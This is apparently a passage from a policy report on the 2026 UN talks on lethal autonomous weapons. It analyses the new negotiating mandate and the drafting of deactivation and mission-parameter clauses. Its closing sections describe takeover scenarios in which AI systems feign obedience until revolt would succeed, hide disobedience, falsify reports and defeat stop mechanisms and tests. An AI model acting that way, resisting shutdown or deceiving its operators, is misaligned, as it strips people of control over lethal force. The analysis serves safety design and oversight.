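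The parties formally endorsed the expert group's set of elements. They never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, and could not agree on the opening part of a final declaration. They also did not review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the usual purpose of a Review Conference.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Løvold gives the most detailed account of the closed meetings. He works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and some of his account repeats what delegates told one another in the corridors.

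By Thursday evening, he writes, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the two-year proposal. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". The draft now also said the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

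On Friday afternoon, the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, but few people seemed to know what it meant. Overnight, the wording changed to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then to the same instrument without that presumption. France had been seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

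At around 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 a.m. both phrases were gone. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

By this account, supporters of a treaty had given up their main demand before Russia made its last objections. The 2 a.m. text did not require the instrument to be binding, so restoring the word "negotiate" would not have secured a treaty. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" probably mattered more, because keeping it would at least have required the group to draft some.

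### Who blocked a treaty?

Reports agree that Russia obstructed the talks but differ about the United States. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately delayed the discussions and did not act in good faith, while the American delegation sought a text that everyone could accept. Løvold describes both governments as gradually weakening the proposal. ABC Color blames Russia, the United States and Israel for blocking progress throughout the week. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) says that these three and several other states considered the demands premature and excessive. The final document does not name any state as responsible.

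These accounts are compatible if they refer to different outcomes. The United States openly opposed a binding result in its working paper, but it may still have tried to find wording for a weaker decision. Russia seems to have resisted even a weaker decision until the last hour.

The number of states on the other side is also uncertain. 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*, citing the German broadcaster DW, says that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban, while the Guardian counted more than 100 that wanted new law. The Guardian's report, as Antena 3 relays it, is not fully consistent about Europe. It lists European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to accept one, but Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. Both could be true if those three governments preferred a non-binding agreement but would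 have accepted a protocol. In that case, a count of "supporters" includes some states that would not have insisted on a treaty.

### What the new mandate commits states to

The expert group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted by Løvold). According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to specify which IHL principles and requirements apply to LAWS and how to implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. It must also recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

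The 2023 mandate told the group to "consider and formulate" a set of elements (UNODA, 2025). The change to "elaborate" is smaller than the English suggests, because UNODA's French text (2025) already used "élaboration" for "formulate". The more important change is that the group now has to draft the instrument itself, rather than only list its possible contents, and take a position on its legal status by a fixed date.

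The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, proposed by Russia, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty. But unlike the expert group, that committee knew from the start what kind of document it was writing. ABC Color reported that the parties had agreed to open formal negotiations, but the decision does not go that far. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the work would require intensive negotiations even though the mandate did not state this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

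The group could fulfil its mandate by writing a guide to existing law, because the mandate does not require the instrument to prohibit or restrict any weapon. Such a guide might explain what control a commander needs over a loitering munition that searches a town for two hours, but governments would be free to ignore it.

The group also works by consensus, so a single government can stop it from recommending a protocol. Even if the group did recommend one, the same government could block the protocol at the parties' meeting in 2028. Supporters of a treaty can likewise block a non-binding text. If both sides do so, the group may report a list of options, as it did in 2022.

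A protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. The United States or Russia could therefore allow one to be adopted without joining it, as states have done with earlier CCW protocols. Their opposition suggests that they also want to stop other governments from setting a standard by which the world would judge American and Russian weapons.

The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress to the parties' meeting on 10–12 November, which will be the first formal opportunity to see whether the draft contains any prohibitions.

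### Was it an achievement?

Thöni, speaking both as the conference's president and for Switzerland, said he was "particularly pleased" with the result, according to A News. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that he told reporters the coming work would clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which it allows but states can regulate. Switzerland's satisfaction is partly relief, because it had just presided over a conference that nearly produced nothing. But this was also the first time in more than a decade of talks that the parties had ordered anyone to write an instrument on LAWS.

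Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a "glass half full or half empty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). She said a binding instrument was still possible, and regretted that the conference had not reviewed the convention at a time when wars and civilian deaths were increasing.

The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but said that the very large majority in favour of negotiating had sent a strong signal. It also said the matter was urgent because AI systems had shown in 2026 that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. This reason had been less prominent in earlier years. The mandate, as reported, does not specifically address that danger.

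Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay endangered civilians because armed forces were already deploying the technology. Brazil was one of the seven states that had wanted a protocol within a year. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Campaigners said the same after the previous Review Conference, in December 2021. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, called on committed states to lead an outside process like those on landmines and cluster munitions, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Five years later, no government has started one, and the seven states still brought their plan for a protocol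 to the CCW.

One or more governments start an outside process by inviting others to negotiate and setting the rules themselves. States that oppose the aim can stay away, but they can't veto the result. In October 1996 Canada challenged other governments to conclude a ban on anti-personnel mines within about a year, and they signed it in December 1997. The process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, began after states at a 2006 CCW Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing states to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. That took 15 months, the period Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch mentioned in Geneva when she rejected the American request for five years.

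States could also negotiate through the General Assembly, as they did for the nuclear ban treaty. The Assembly voted to convene a conference in December 2016, and the treaty was adopted by 122 votes less than seven months later. A conference on autonomous weapons would include states that have never joined the CCW, such as Indonesia, and would use the UN's meeting rooms and staff. But according to 日本時事新聞, the text that received 163 votes in October 2026 asked the CCW's parties to move towards negotiations and did not call a separate conference. Some governments that voted for it might oppose one.

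### A strong treaty or a wide one?

Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would be of little use if the dozens of countries that accepted it made no autonomous weapons, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). 日本時事新聞 similarly argues that if Russia, China, North Korea and the United States stayed out of a protocol, Japan would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

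Supporters reply that a treaty can put pressure on governments that have not joined it. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes their 2021 plan, in which willing states would agree first and then press the others, as largely happened with anti-personnel mines. Members would also stop producing and exporting the banned weapons and could refuse to help allies use them. Such a treaty could restrain future buyers, even if not Russia.

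The precedents support only part of this. A News wrote in 2021 that mines and cluster munitions were "practically outlawed worldwide", but since then Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. None of the three had joined the ban. The recent European withdrawals from the mine treaty also suggest that such pressure has limits, and governments at war may decide that they need autonomous drones.

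A treaty on LAWS might also start with fewer military powers than those treaties did. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined the ban on cluster munitions, but in November 2026 all four preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons. If they stayed out, the treaty would lack several producers whose example might have influenced others.

The case for keeping the major powers in the talks depends on what they will accept. In September they agreed to little beyond existing law, and in November they would not promise to negotiate prohibitions. A text on those terms could give military lawyers a common vocabulary and help armies train their crews, but it would add little human control in a country whose government already believes its weapons comply with the law. Supporters of a treaty would therefore lose fairly little by going ahead without the major powers, unless the American or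 Russian position changes.

They could do so without abandoning the CCW. The United States, Russia and China rejected the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but all three have joined the weaker CCW protocol on mines, as revised in 1996. Similarly, many states could ban the use of autonomous weapons against people while the military powers accept a looser text in Geneva. The drawback is that forces in the same coalition might have to follow different rules. Waiting for the military powers also has a drawback, because some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or build, even for criminal groups, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR.

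## What does the text say about switching a weapon off?

Two provisions in the expert group's drafts dealt directly with stopping a weapon. The deactivation clause covered off switches and mechanisms that make a weapon disable itself. The mission-parameters clause was meant to keep a weapon from changing its own orders, such as where it may attack and for how long.

### Did both clauses survive?

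The clause on mission parameters, paragraph 36(d), almost certainly stayed in the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record how it understood that paragraph hours before the group adopted its report. It would have had little reason to do so if the chair had already removed the clause.

The evidence for the deactivation clause is less direct. On 1 September Human Rights Watch listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the points that governments should keep. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not include that ability in its list of what they cut. The lettering of the paragraphs is also consistent with the clause having been kept. In July, mission parameters came under (c) and deactivation under (d). According to the United Nations transcript, the chair split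 an earlier item in two on 3 September. That split explains why Türkiye found mission parameters at (d) and suggests that deactivation had moved to (e).

So both clauses probably survived, though perhaps in weaker form. Stop Killer Robots complained that the final changes had weakened the measures for limiting harm to civilians, according to Arab48's *128 دولة تتوافق على خطوة لتنظيم الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026). None of these accounts quotes either clause as adopted. The wording below therefore comes from the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS and the changes delegates discussed in September. UNODA lists three later drafts, from June, July and September 2026, so the adopted wording may differ.

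### "Should", "timely" and "and/or"

Under the December draft, states should make sure that the weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and/or have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

The draft does not define the three mechanisms, but the CCW's mines protocol, revised in 1996, defines almost identical terms. A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition. Self-neutralisation makes the munition inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. All three work without anyone deciding at that moment to stop the weapon.

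The word "should" makes the clause a recommendation. Elsewhere, the December draft said that states "must" take the listed measures into account when they design, develop and use LAWS, but a government could meet that requirement by considering an off switch and deciding against it. The adopted text no longer refers to design and development.

In September, delegations argued again over how binding the measures should be. Norway praised a new introductory sentence because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional, according to the United Nations transcript. Israel wanted it to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. None of these versions would require an off switch, though an army that fielded a weapon without one would be ignoring the text's advice. Commanders would still have their existing duty to call off an unlawful attack where feasible.

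The clause sets no time limit for "timely" deactivation and does not specify what it must come before. The most protective reading is that a person must be able to stop the weapon before its next strike. A manufacturer could argue that stopping it before the end of the mission is timely enough. The clause also doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon, so another machine might meet the requirement.

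The words "and/or" weaken the clause most because they let a state choose between a weapon that someone can deactivate in time and one that disables itself. "Timely" applies only to the first option, so the draft sets no deadline for a weapon to disable itself.

Suppose the radar-hunting munition has no radio link and a timer that ends its flight after two hours. Twenty minutes after launch, the commander learns that the radar has moved into a school yard but cannot contact the munition. At 50 minutes, before the timer runs out, the munition finds the radar and dives. It met the recommendation throughout its flight because it carried a self-deactivation mechanism, even though no one could have recalled it.

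Replacing "and/or" with "and" would also create a problem, because some weapons, such as torpedoes deep underwater, are very hard to reach by radio. A workable rule could require a self-disabling mechanism in every weapon and a means of recall wherever a communication link is feasible. A government that built a weapon without a link would then have to explain why one was not feasible.

China, by contrast, wanted weaker wording. It pointed out that some small systems deactivate automatically once they lose their connection, and proposed that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" during development. This would have removed the word "timely" and let the developer decide whether a weapon needed any such capability. The proposal is odd because China had earlier treated a weapon's inability to stop once started as one mark of an unacceptable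 weapon.

### Five ways to stop a weapon

The clause does not specify which technology to use. The main options are a radio command, a timer, a geographic boundary, loss of power and physical destruction. An enemy can interfere with some of these by jamming, or transmitting enough noise on a frequency that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Jamming can block the link to the operator and the satellite signals that many weapons use to find their position.

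| Means | What it depends on | What jamming does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio command | A link and an attentive operator | May block the command | Useless if the weapon has no receiver |
| Timer | An internal clock | Nothing, if the clock needs no outside signal | Cannot end the mission early |
| Geographic boundary | The weapon's knowledge of its position | May make the weapon misjudge where it is | Allows wrong strikes inside the boundary |
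| Loss of power | A battery or fuel tank running out | Nothing | Nobody chooses the moment |
| Destruction | A built-in charge, or another weapon that can find it | Blocks a remote order, but not an automatic charge | Debris or an explosion may hurt people |

A radio command is the only one of these that lets a distant commander act on new information without finding the weapon and shooting it down. It is also the easiest to block, and jamming is likely to be worst near the target, because the enemy has most reason to put its jammers there. If the link is one-way, the commander won't know whether the order arrived.

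A boundary is only as reliable as the weapon's navigation. Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows as it flies. If the estimate is wrong by two kilometres, the drone may attack two kilometres outside its permitted area while its software calculates that it is still inside. A false satellite signal can have the same effect. Engineers could program the drone to stop attacking when its position estimate is too uncertain, but the enemy could then protect its radars by jamming the navigation signals.

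How well a limited battery works as a way to stop a weapon depends on the weapon. A small electric drone has to come down fairly soon, but a ground sensor that sleeps between detections could wait for months. The explosive may remain dangerous after the power runs out. The owner could also shoot down a stray weapon, but would have to find it first, and a munition built to evade enemy air defences is also a difficult target for its owner.

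Armies build weapons that work without a link because they expect the link to fail. A recall command would then fail too, so such a weapon needs another way to stop. Its designers could make it stop when it loses contact, as in the small systems that China described. For example, a munition might disarm itself unless it received a fresh permission every ten minutes. At 120 km/h it could travel up to 20 km after its last contact, far less than it could cover in two hours. But the enemy could then disarm it with ten minutes of jamming, and the army would lose the advantage of a weapon that works without a link. Under the "and/or" wording, the army can choose a munition that keeps operating without contact, as long as it disables itself at some point.

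Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can no longer abort an attack, but that an autonomous weapon's software still can. This would help if an ambulance drove up beside the target and the software recognised it. However, the software can react only to things that its designers anticipated and its sensors can pick up, which rules out the signing of a ceasefire. It is also unlikely to detect its own error if it has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher.

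### Limits that take effect without a command

If nobody can reach a weapon after launch, the limits people set beforehand have to stop it. The December draft mentioned limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". A time limit ends the whole operation, and a geographical limit prevents attacks outside the boundary. A limit on target types prevents some attacks but does not end the mission, so a munition that may attack only radars could keep looking for them until its fuel ran out.

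A limit on the number of engagements needs only a counter, which works without a radio link, a clock or position data. The limit matters more for a gun turret or an aircraft with several missiles than for a munition that destroys itself when it strikes, which can attack only once anyway. Norway called such a limit a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intentions, because the weapon would need a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks.

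Counting attacks is harder with a swarm. Suppose a commander releases 40 one-way drones and wants at most ten attacks. While the drones can communicate, they can keep a common count and stop after the tenth. If jamming separates them, each drone can count only its own attack, and all 40 may strike. The commander could prevent this by arming only ten drones, but then the other 30 could not attack. A rule on the number of engagements would therefore have to specify whether the limit applied to each weapon or to the group.

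In August the chair removed the reference to the number of engagements. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered it but wanted it restored as concrete guidance, and Nigeria called it an important safeguard. Denmark welcomed the removal. On 3 September the chair said that the paragraph on measures was essentially in line with the group's 2023 conclusions, which recommended limits on target types, duration and scope. That suggests the reference had not been restored, though the chair also said he had added clarifications.

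China objected to more of the list. It found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too restrictive and wanted to keep only the types of target. This would have removed the limits on duration and geographical scope, which do most to end an operation when nobody can reach the weapon. The ICRC had told the same meeting that the measures were already general, since they set no maximum area or time.

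### Can the weapon change its own limits?

Under the December draft, states should ensure that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. All the other limits depend on this clause because a timer, for example, stops a weapon only if the weapon cannot reset it.

The word "significantly" permits small changes, and small changes add up. Suppose software enlarges a munition's 100-square-kilometre search area by 5% every ten minutes because it has found nothing. After two hours, the area would be about 180 square kilometres. Even a single small change can have serious effects, since moving a boundary by 200 metres could bring a hospital inside it.

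By 3 September the chair was using "material" throughout the text because he considered words such as "substantially" too ambiguous. Lawyers often call a change material if it would have affected someone's decision. If the adopted clause means this, a change is material when the commander would not have launched the weapon under the new parameters, which is a better test than the percentage change in a parameter. But the chair did not offer that definition, and a government could just as easily read "material" as "large".

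The draft did not define "mission parameters" either. Human Rights Watch described the July version as covering a weapon's target parameters as well as its mission parameters. If the clause covered only time and area, a weapon's software could add lorries to a target list of tanks without violating it.

Israel objected to requiring human involvement in every such change. The wording under discussion allowed modifications that a human had "executed or authorized", whereas Israel wanted to forbid only those made "in a way that would violate IHL". Its delegate argued that a system might lawfully update itself within legal and technical constraints that people had set earlier. That is reasonable when a system changes route to avoid a storm, but Israel's wording would also let software expand the search area and extend an attack into a district that no person had assessed beforehand, as long as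 the result was lawful.

China feared that the clause would require constant human control because it barred changes to the parameters after activation without human involvement. The word "authorized" seems to resolve part of this objection, since a commander could approve a specific change in advance, such as moving to a second search area if the first was empty.

Türkiye reads the text as still allowing functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters a human has authorised. This reading also depends on permission given in advance, and it fits the December wording because a weapon that acts within its parameters has not modified them. How much control remains depends on how narrow the parameters are. If a commander authorises two hours over a defined area, the clause can protect that limit, but if the commander authorises the weapon to search as long and as far as necessary,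 there is almost nothing to modify and the clause would have no effect.

A munition allowed to evade interceptors to protect itself could also evade one fired by its own side after something had gone wrong. The people who authorised this function in advance would have made one of the remaining ways of stopping the munition less reliable, possibly without realising it.

The clause also does not cover every change in a weapon's behaviour. An image recogniser that engineers froze before launch cannot learn during the mission, but it can still misidentify a vehicle that looks different in snow. The weapon may then attack something the commander never intended, even though the parameters the commander set have not changed.

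### Numbers in the mines protocol

The CCW's parties have written far more exact rules on stopping a weapon. The 1996 mines protocol allows at most 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 still functions after 120 days.

In a field of 1,000 such mines, at least 900 must have destroyed themselves by day 30, and at most one may still work by day 120. If 100 remain after day 30, the backup must disable at least 99 of them, a failure rate of no more than 1%. The disabled mines may still contain explosive that someone has to clear, and a civilian who enters the field on day 60 could still meet a live mine. The rule leaves considerable danger, but its numerical limits let everyone see how much the parties accepted.

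These figures also give an army's engineers a definite result to test for. Testing 1,000 mines would not be enough to establish the final rate, because a design that fails an average of once in 1,000 would pass such a test without a failure more than a third of the time. About 3,000 mines in a row would have to stop working before the army could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was no higher than one in 1,000.

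The December draft on LAWS sets no acceptable failure rate for self-deactivation. If an army tested 1,000 munitions and the mechanism failed in 100 of them, or even 500, a military lawyer could not tell from the draft whether that was acceptable. The draft also sets no deadline by which the mechanism must work and, unlike the mines protocol, does not recommend a backup.

Negotiators would need different figures from those for mines. A scattered mine stays where it lands, but a loitering munition keeps moving and searching for targets, so 30 days would be far too long for a two-hour mission. A more useful standard would limit the share of munitions that can still attack a few minutes after their permitted time runs out. Even so, one figure would be unlikely to suit all of a drone, a ship's gun and a weapon waiting on the seabed.

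The mines protocol handled such differences by setting stricter rules for some weapons than for others. It sets maximum failure rates for scattered anti-personnel mines, but requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a backup, only "to the extent feasible". The deactivation clause resembles the anti-vehicle rule but is only a recommendation.

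In September 2026 Ukraine defended a provision in the list of measures, apparently the deactivation clause, by saying it had parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. The 1907 rule on naval mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after their users lost control of them.

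## Could people halt AI weapons that had turned against them?

The 1907 rule on naval mines could rely on a simple mechanism because a drifting mine does nothing to stay armed, whereas an AI system might resist being disarmed. An AI system defects when it deliberately refuses its operators' orders to pursue other ends. "Refuses" describes its behaviour and does not imply consciousness. The software registers the order, but its planning leads to a different action.

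People could probably halt many AI weapons that had turned against them, mainly because of limited battery life, locks and timers. The wording agreed in September 2026 does not appear to require any of the features that would matter most.

### Waiting for the right moment

Holden Karnofsky described a well-known version of the scenario in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes without argument that AI systems with human-like planning and research abilities will coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. In his scenario, companies and governments adopt the systems because they are useful, and some of the systems end up operating military drones and aircraft. They mostly behave well while an isolated revolt would fail. Karnofsky compares this to a civil war, in which people avoid doomed attacks on their government but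 join in quickly once they see a real chance of success.

AI systems could resist being halted without being cleverer than people, if there were enough of them. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and their reserves.

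Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which Karnofsky cites, describes a different scenario, in which a shock such as a war or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to malfunction and the disruption spreads to others. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems cooperate until people have given them factories and weapons, and then wipe out humanity.

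To test the Geneva wording, it is enough to suppose that many AI systems that already fly drones, assign targets or relay orders stop obeying at about the same time. Such coordination is no longer purely hypothetical. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had together exceeded their authority in an attack on the company Hugging Face, although those agents controlled no weapons.

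### Faults, hackers and unlawful orders

A drone that does not respond to a recall order may have a broken receiver. It won't resist repair, and a spare receiver or a timer will usually solve the problem. A hacked drone follows the hacker's commands, but its owner can change the codes or cut the link. A drone carrying out an unlawful order is under its commander's control, so giving that commander an off switch won't help.

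A defecting system receives a lawful order from the right person and does something else. It may also hide its disobedience, for example by falsely reporting that it has landed. Spare receivers and new authentication codes don't help, because the system has already received the order and verified its sender.

Operators would struggle to tell these cases apart in the first few minutes, since in most of them the drone keeps flying. A good stop mechanism therefore has to work before anyone knows the cause. The cases can also overlap. Karnofsky expects defecting systems to look for security holes in other computers, so software that defects from one army could hack another.

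### Written for error and misuse

The Geneva drafts deal with mistakes and with people who misuse weapons. In the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the measures against risk included realistic testing, training, understandable screens, and steps to reduce data bias and operators' overtrust in machines. The screens, instructions and training were meant to reduce "unintended engagements". The draft also required states to investigate possible violations of international humanitarian law (IHL). These measures make sense if the weapon works as designed or fails by accident.

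Russia came closest to raising the other possibility, although it opposes new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate proposed on 3 September 2026 to restore a sentence that the expert group had agreed in 2019. Under that sentence, states should consider several risks "as appropriate", including "risk of loss of control of the system", the spread of the weapons and their acquisition by terrorists. The chair set the paragraph aside for later discussion. When he summarised the adopted report the following week, he mentioned a broad range of risk-mitigation measures but did not say whether this was one of them.

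Even if the sentence stayed in the text, "loss of control" would cover a jammed radio as well as a weapon that refuses orders, and a state could comply by considering the risk and doing nothing about it.

### What would a stop have to do?

To halt AI weapons that had turned against them, people would need a shutdown mechanism that the weapons' own software couldn't block. If the targeting software controls whether a recall order shuts the weapon down, the order fails when that software doesn't comply. Pakistan raised a related concern in September when it objected to removing the word "human" before "control". Its delegate said the new wording could suggest that "a machine could control itself", according to the United Nations transcript.

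Pakistan also distinguished a commander's care from the capacity to control the weapon. A commander may study the map, follow every procedure and decide in good faith that an attack is lawful, yet be unable to constrain what the weapon does next. Norway proposed that people "must retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments", including when circumstances change, and explained that this did not mean constant direct control. Such a rule would have helped if AI weapons turned against people, provided that "capacity" meant a means of stopping the weapon that its own software could not block. The chair's summary of the adopted text does not mention such a capacity.

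A stop command must also reach many drones at once, because a crew that can chase one stray drone can't chase thousands. But an enemy who obtained a universal stop code could ground the whole fleet. An army could limit that risk by giving each group of drones a separate code, though it would then have to send many codes in an emergency.

Stopping the weapons is not enough if the software that directs them keeps running, because it could send more drones or give false orders to human crews. If "operating together" is as loose a test as Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!, the agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might cover some of this software. Programs that only recommend targets, schedule supplies or pass on messages probably still fall outside it.

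The draft's wording on command has a related gap. On 3 September a speaker from Nottingham University pointed out that one paragraph now required a "responsible chain of command and control" without the word "human", although another paragraph still included the word. A general who left the middle of the chain to software could cite the paragraph without "human" as justification.

The rules would also have to apply outside armed conflict. AI weapons could turn against people in peacetime, starting on a test range or in a depot, and police drones could do so too. The September text ties control and human judgement to the law applicable in armed conflict. If a country's own drones attacked its people with no human enemy involved, lawyers might doubt that there was an armed conflict, because international humanitarian law regulates fighting between states and organised armed groups.

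Finally, the rules would have to bind the states most likely to give AI systems control of large forces. A treaty may be needed even though no government wants weapons it can't control, because a government that fears a rival more than its own software may still remove a lock that delays its weapons by a few seconds. If the software then turns against the government, other countries may suffer as well.

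The table compares the agreed text, the proposals of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the three loop arrangements with these conditions.

| Text or arrangement | Works without the system's cooperation | Stops many units at once | Covers command software | Applies outside armed conflict | Binds the main military powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2026 text | Not required | Not required | Unclear | Mostly not | No |
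| ICRC proposals | Partly, through self-deactivation with a backup | Indirectly, by limiting the scale of operations | Mostly not | Partly | Only those that join a treaty |
| In the loop | Only with a physical lock | Yes, with a lock on every unit | Only if people can check its information elsewhere | Yes, if built into the weapon | No |
| On the loop | Only if the override bypasses the software | Only with a shared override | Rarely | Yes, if built into the weapon | No |
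| Out of the loop | Only through limits such as fuel and timers | Yes, with limits on every unit | No | Yes, if built into the weapon | No |

The ICRC's proposals would help more than the agreed text, partly by accident. Its proposed ban on developing LAWS that target people would also apply in peacetime and would leave fewer such weapons for an AI system to misuse. Its limits on how long and where the weapons operate would shorten a revolt only if the weapon's own software could not change them, a condition the ICRC does not specify.

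The September text may be weaker than the table suggests. The 3 September draft said people should consider certain factors "as feasible" when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka warned that this could end up approving unmonitored algorithms in intense fighting, where a commander would say that monitoring was not feasible. It is unclear whether the words stayed in.

### Ten thousand drones

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones in the air and orders them all to stop, but each drone's stop mechanism fails one time in 1,000.

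If the failures are independent, as when a few switches happen to have bad solder, about ten drones will keep flying, and the chance that more than 20 will is only about one in 600. Ten armed drones are dangerous, but an air-defence unit could probably deal with them.

Now suppose that all the drones run the same program, and that a single flaw in it causes every failure. In 999 cases out of 1,000 every drone stops, and in the remaining case none does. The average number that fail to stop is again ten (10,000 divided by 1,000), but the actual number is always either zero or 10,000.

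The army might also choose something in between, such as 100 designs with 100 drones of each, so that a flaw in one design doesn't affect the others.

| Cause of failure | Average number still flying | Chance that any fly on | Number flying in a typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent in each drone | 10 | Almost 100% | About 10 |
| Shared within each of 100 designs | 10 | About 10% | 100 |
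| Shared by all drones | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

A procurement office that looked only at the average would rate these fleets equally, but an army that could survive 100 hostile drones and not 10,000 should prefer either of the first two. But buying 100 designs would be expensive, and armed forces usually prefer common software because it is cheaper to maintain and easier to update.

A separate backup can stop most drones that reject an order to halt. If all 10,000 drones reject the order, but each also has a shutdown timer that fails independently one time in 1,000, the timers will stop all but about ten. The backup helps much less if both mechanisms depend on the same chip, or if the software that rejected the order can also reset the timer.

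### Why tests say little about refusal

Engineers would normally get the figure of one in 1,000 from tests. As with self-deactivating mines, they would need about 3,000 successes in a row, and the tests would have to be a fair sample of later use. If every drone runs the same program, testing 3,000 drones in the same conditions is closer to repeating one test than to running 3,000 independent tests.

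Deliberate refusal is even harder to measure, because it is not random. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems obey as long as disobedience would be futile, so a loyal system and a disloyal one would both pass every test.

Suppose an inspector starts with a 1% suspicion that a fleet's software is disloyal. If disloyal software would pass every test, 3,000 passes leave the suspicion at 1%. The tests are informative only if disloyal software sometimes disobeys during them. If it would disobey once in every 1,000 tests on average, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, and a full set of passes should lower the inspector's suspicion to about one in 2,000. The value of the tests therefore depends on how well the software can distinguish a test from a battle, which the tests may not reveal.

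The Nottingham University speaker proposed defining reliability as the "probability of correct function". That definition works well for a fuse, but for software that might refuse orders, a probability measured on the test range may not hold when refusing would succeed. Realistic tests are still worthwhile because they catch ordinary faults and disobedience that the software fails to hide, but an army can't use them to show that a stop command will still work if its weapons turn against it.

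### Approval the machine cannot do without

A weapon with a human in the loop is supposed to hold fire until a person approves. In many designs, the operator's button only sends a message to the software, which then closes the firing circuit. If the software can close that circuit without the message, it waits for approval only as long as it follows its instructions.

Human approval becomes a real barrier when the weapon physically cannot fire without it. Engineers could put a separate circuit between the software and the detonator. The operator's console would send a single-use code that expires after a minute, and the circuit would connect the detonator only after checking the code. The targeting software would not contain the secret needed to produce a code, and would have no connection that could be used to reprogram the circuit. Coded locks on American nuclear weapons have served a related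 purpose since the 1960s by preventing people who hold a weapon from using it without authorization.

Such a lock is useful when many drones turn against their operators at once. The drones stay harmless unless somebody sends approvals, so people don't have to send 10,000 stop orders. Jamming would block the approvals and leave the drones harmless too, so an army that expects jamming would dislike the lock.

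The lock does not protect against deception. If an AI system controls the video, the map and the list of threats, it could show the operator an enemy launcher where there is really a bus, and the operator would send a valid code. Cold Takes uses the word "fakery" for a similar trick, in which AI systems make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. Operators therefore need a source of information that the system can't alter, such as a separate camera or a soldier who can see the target, and enough time to use it.

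A drone whose explosives are locked is still a fast, heavy object that can crash into a person or an airliner. Preventing the explosives from detonating removes most of the danger from a small drone, but less of the danger from a large aircraft full of fuel.

A supervisor on the loop is in a weaker position, because the weapon fires unless the supervisor acts. The override would have to cut the power or the firing circuit directly. The supervisor would also have to notice the defection in time, using a screen that the defecting system may control.

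### Fuel, ammunition and clocks

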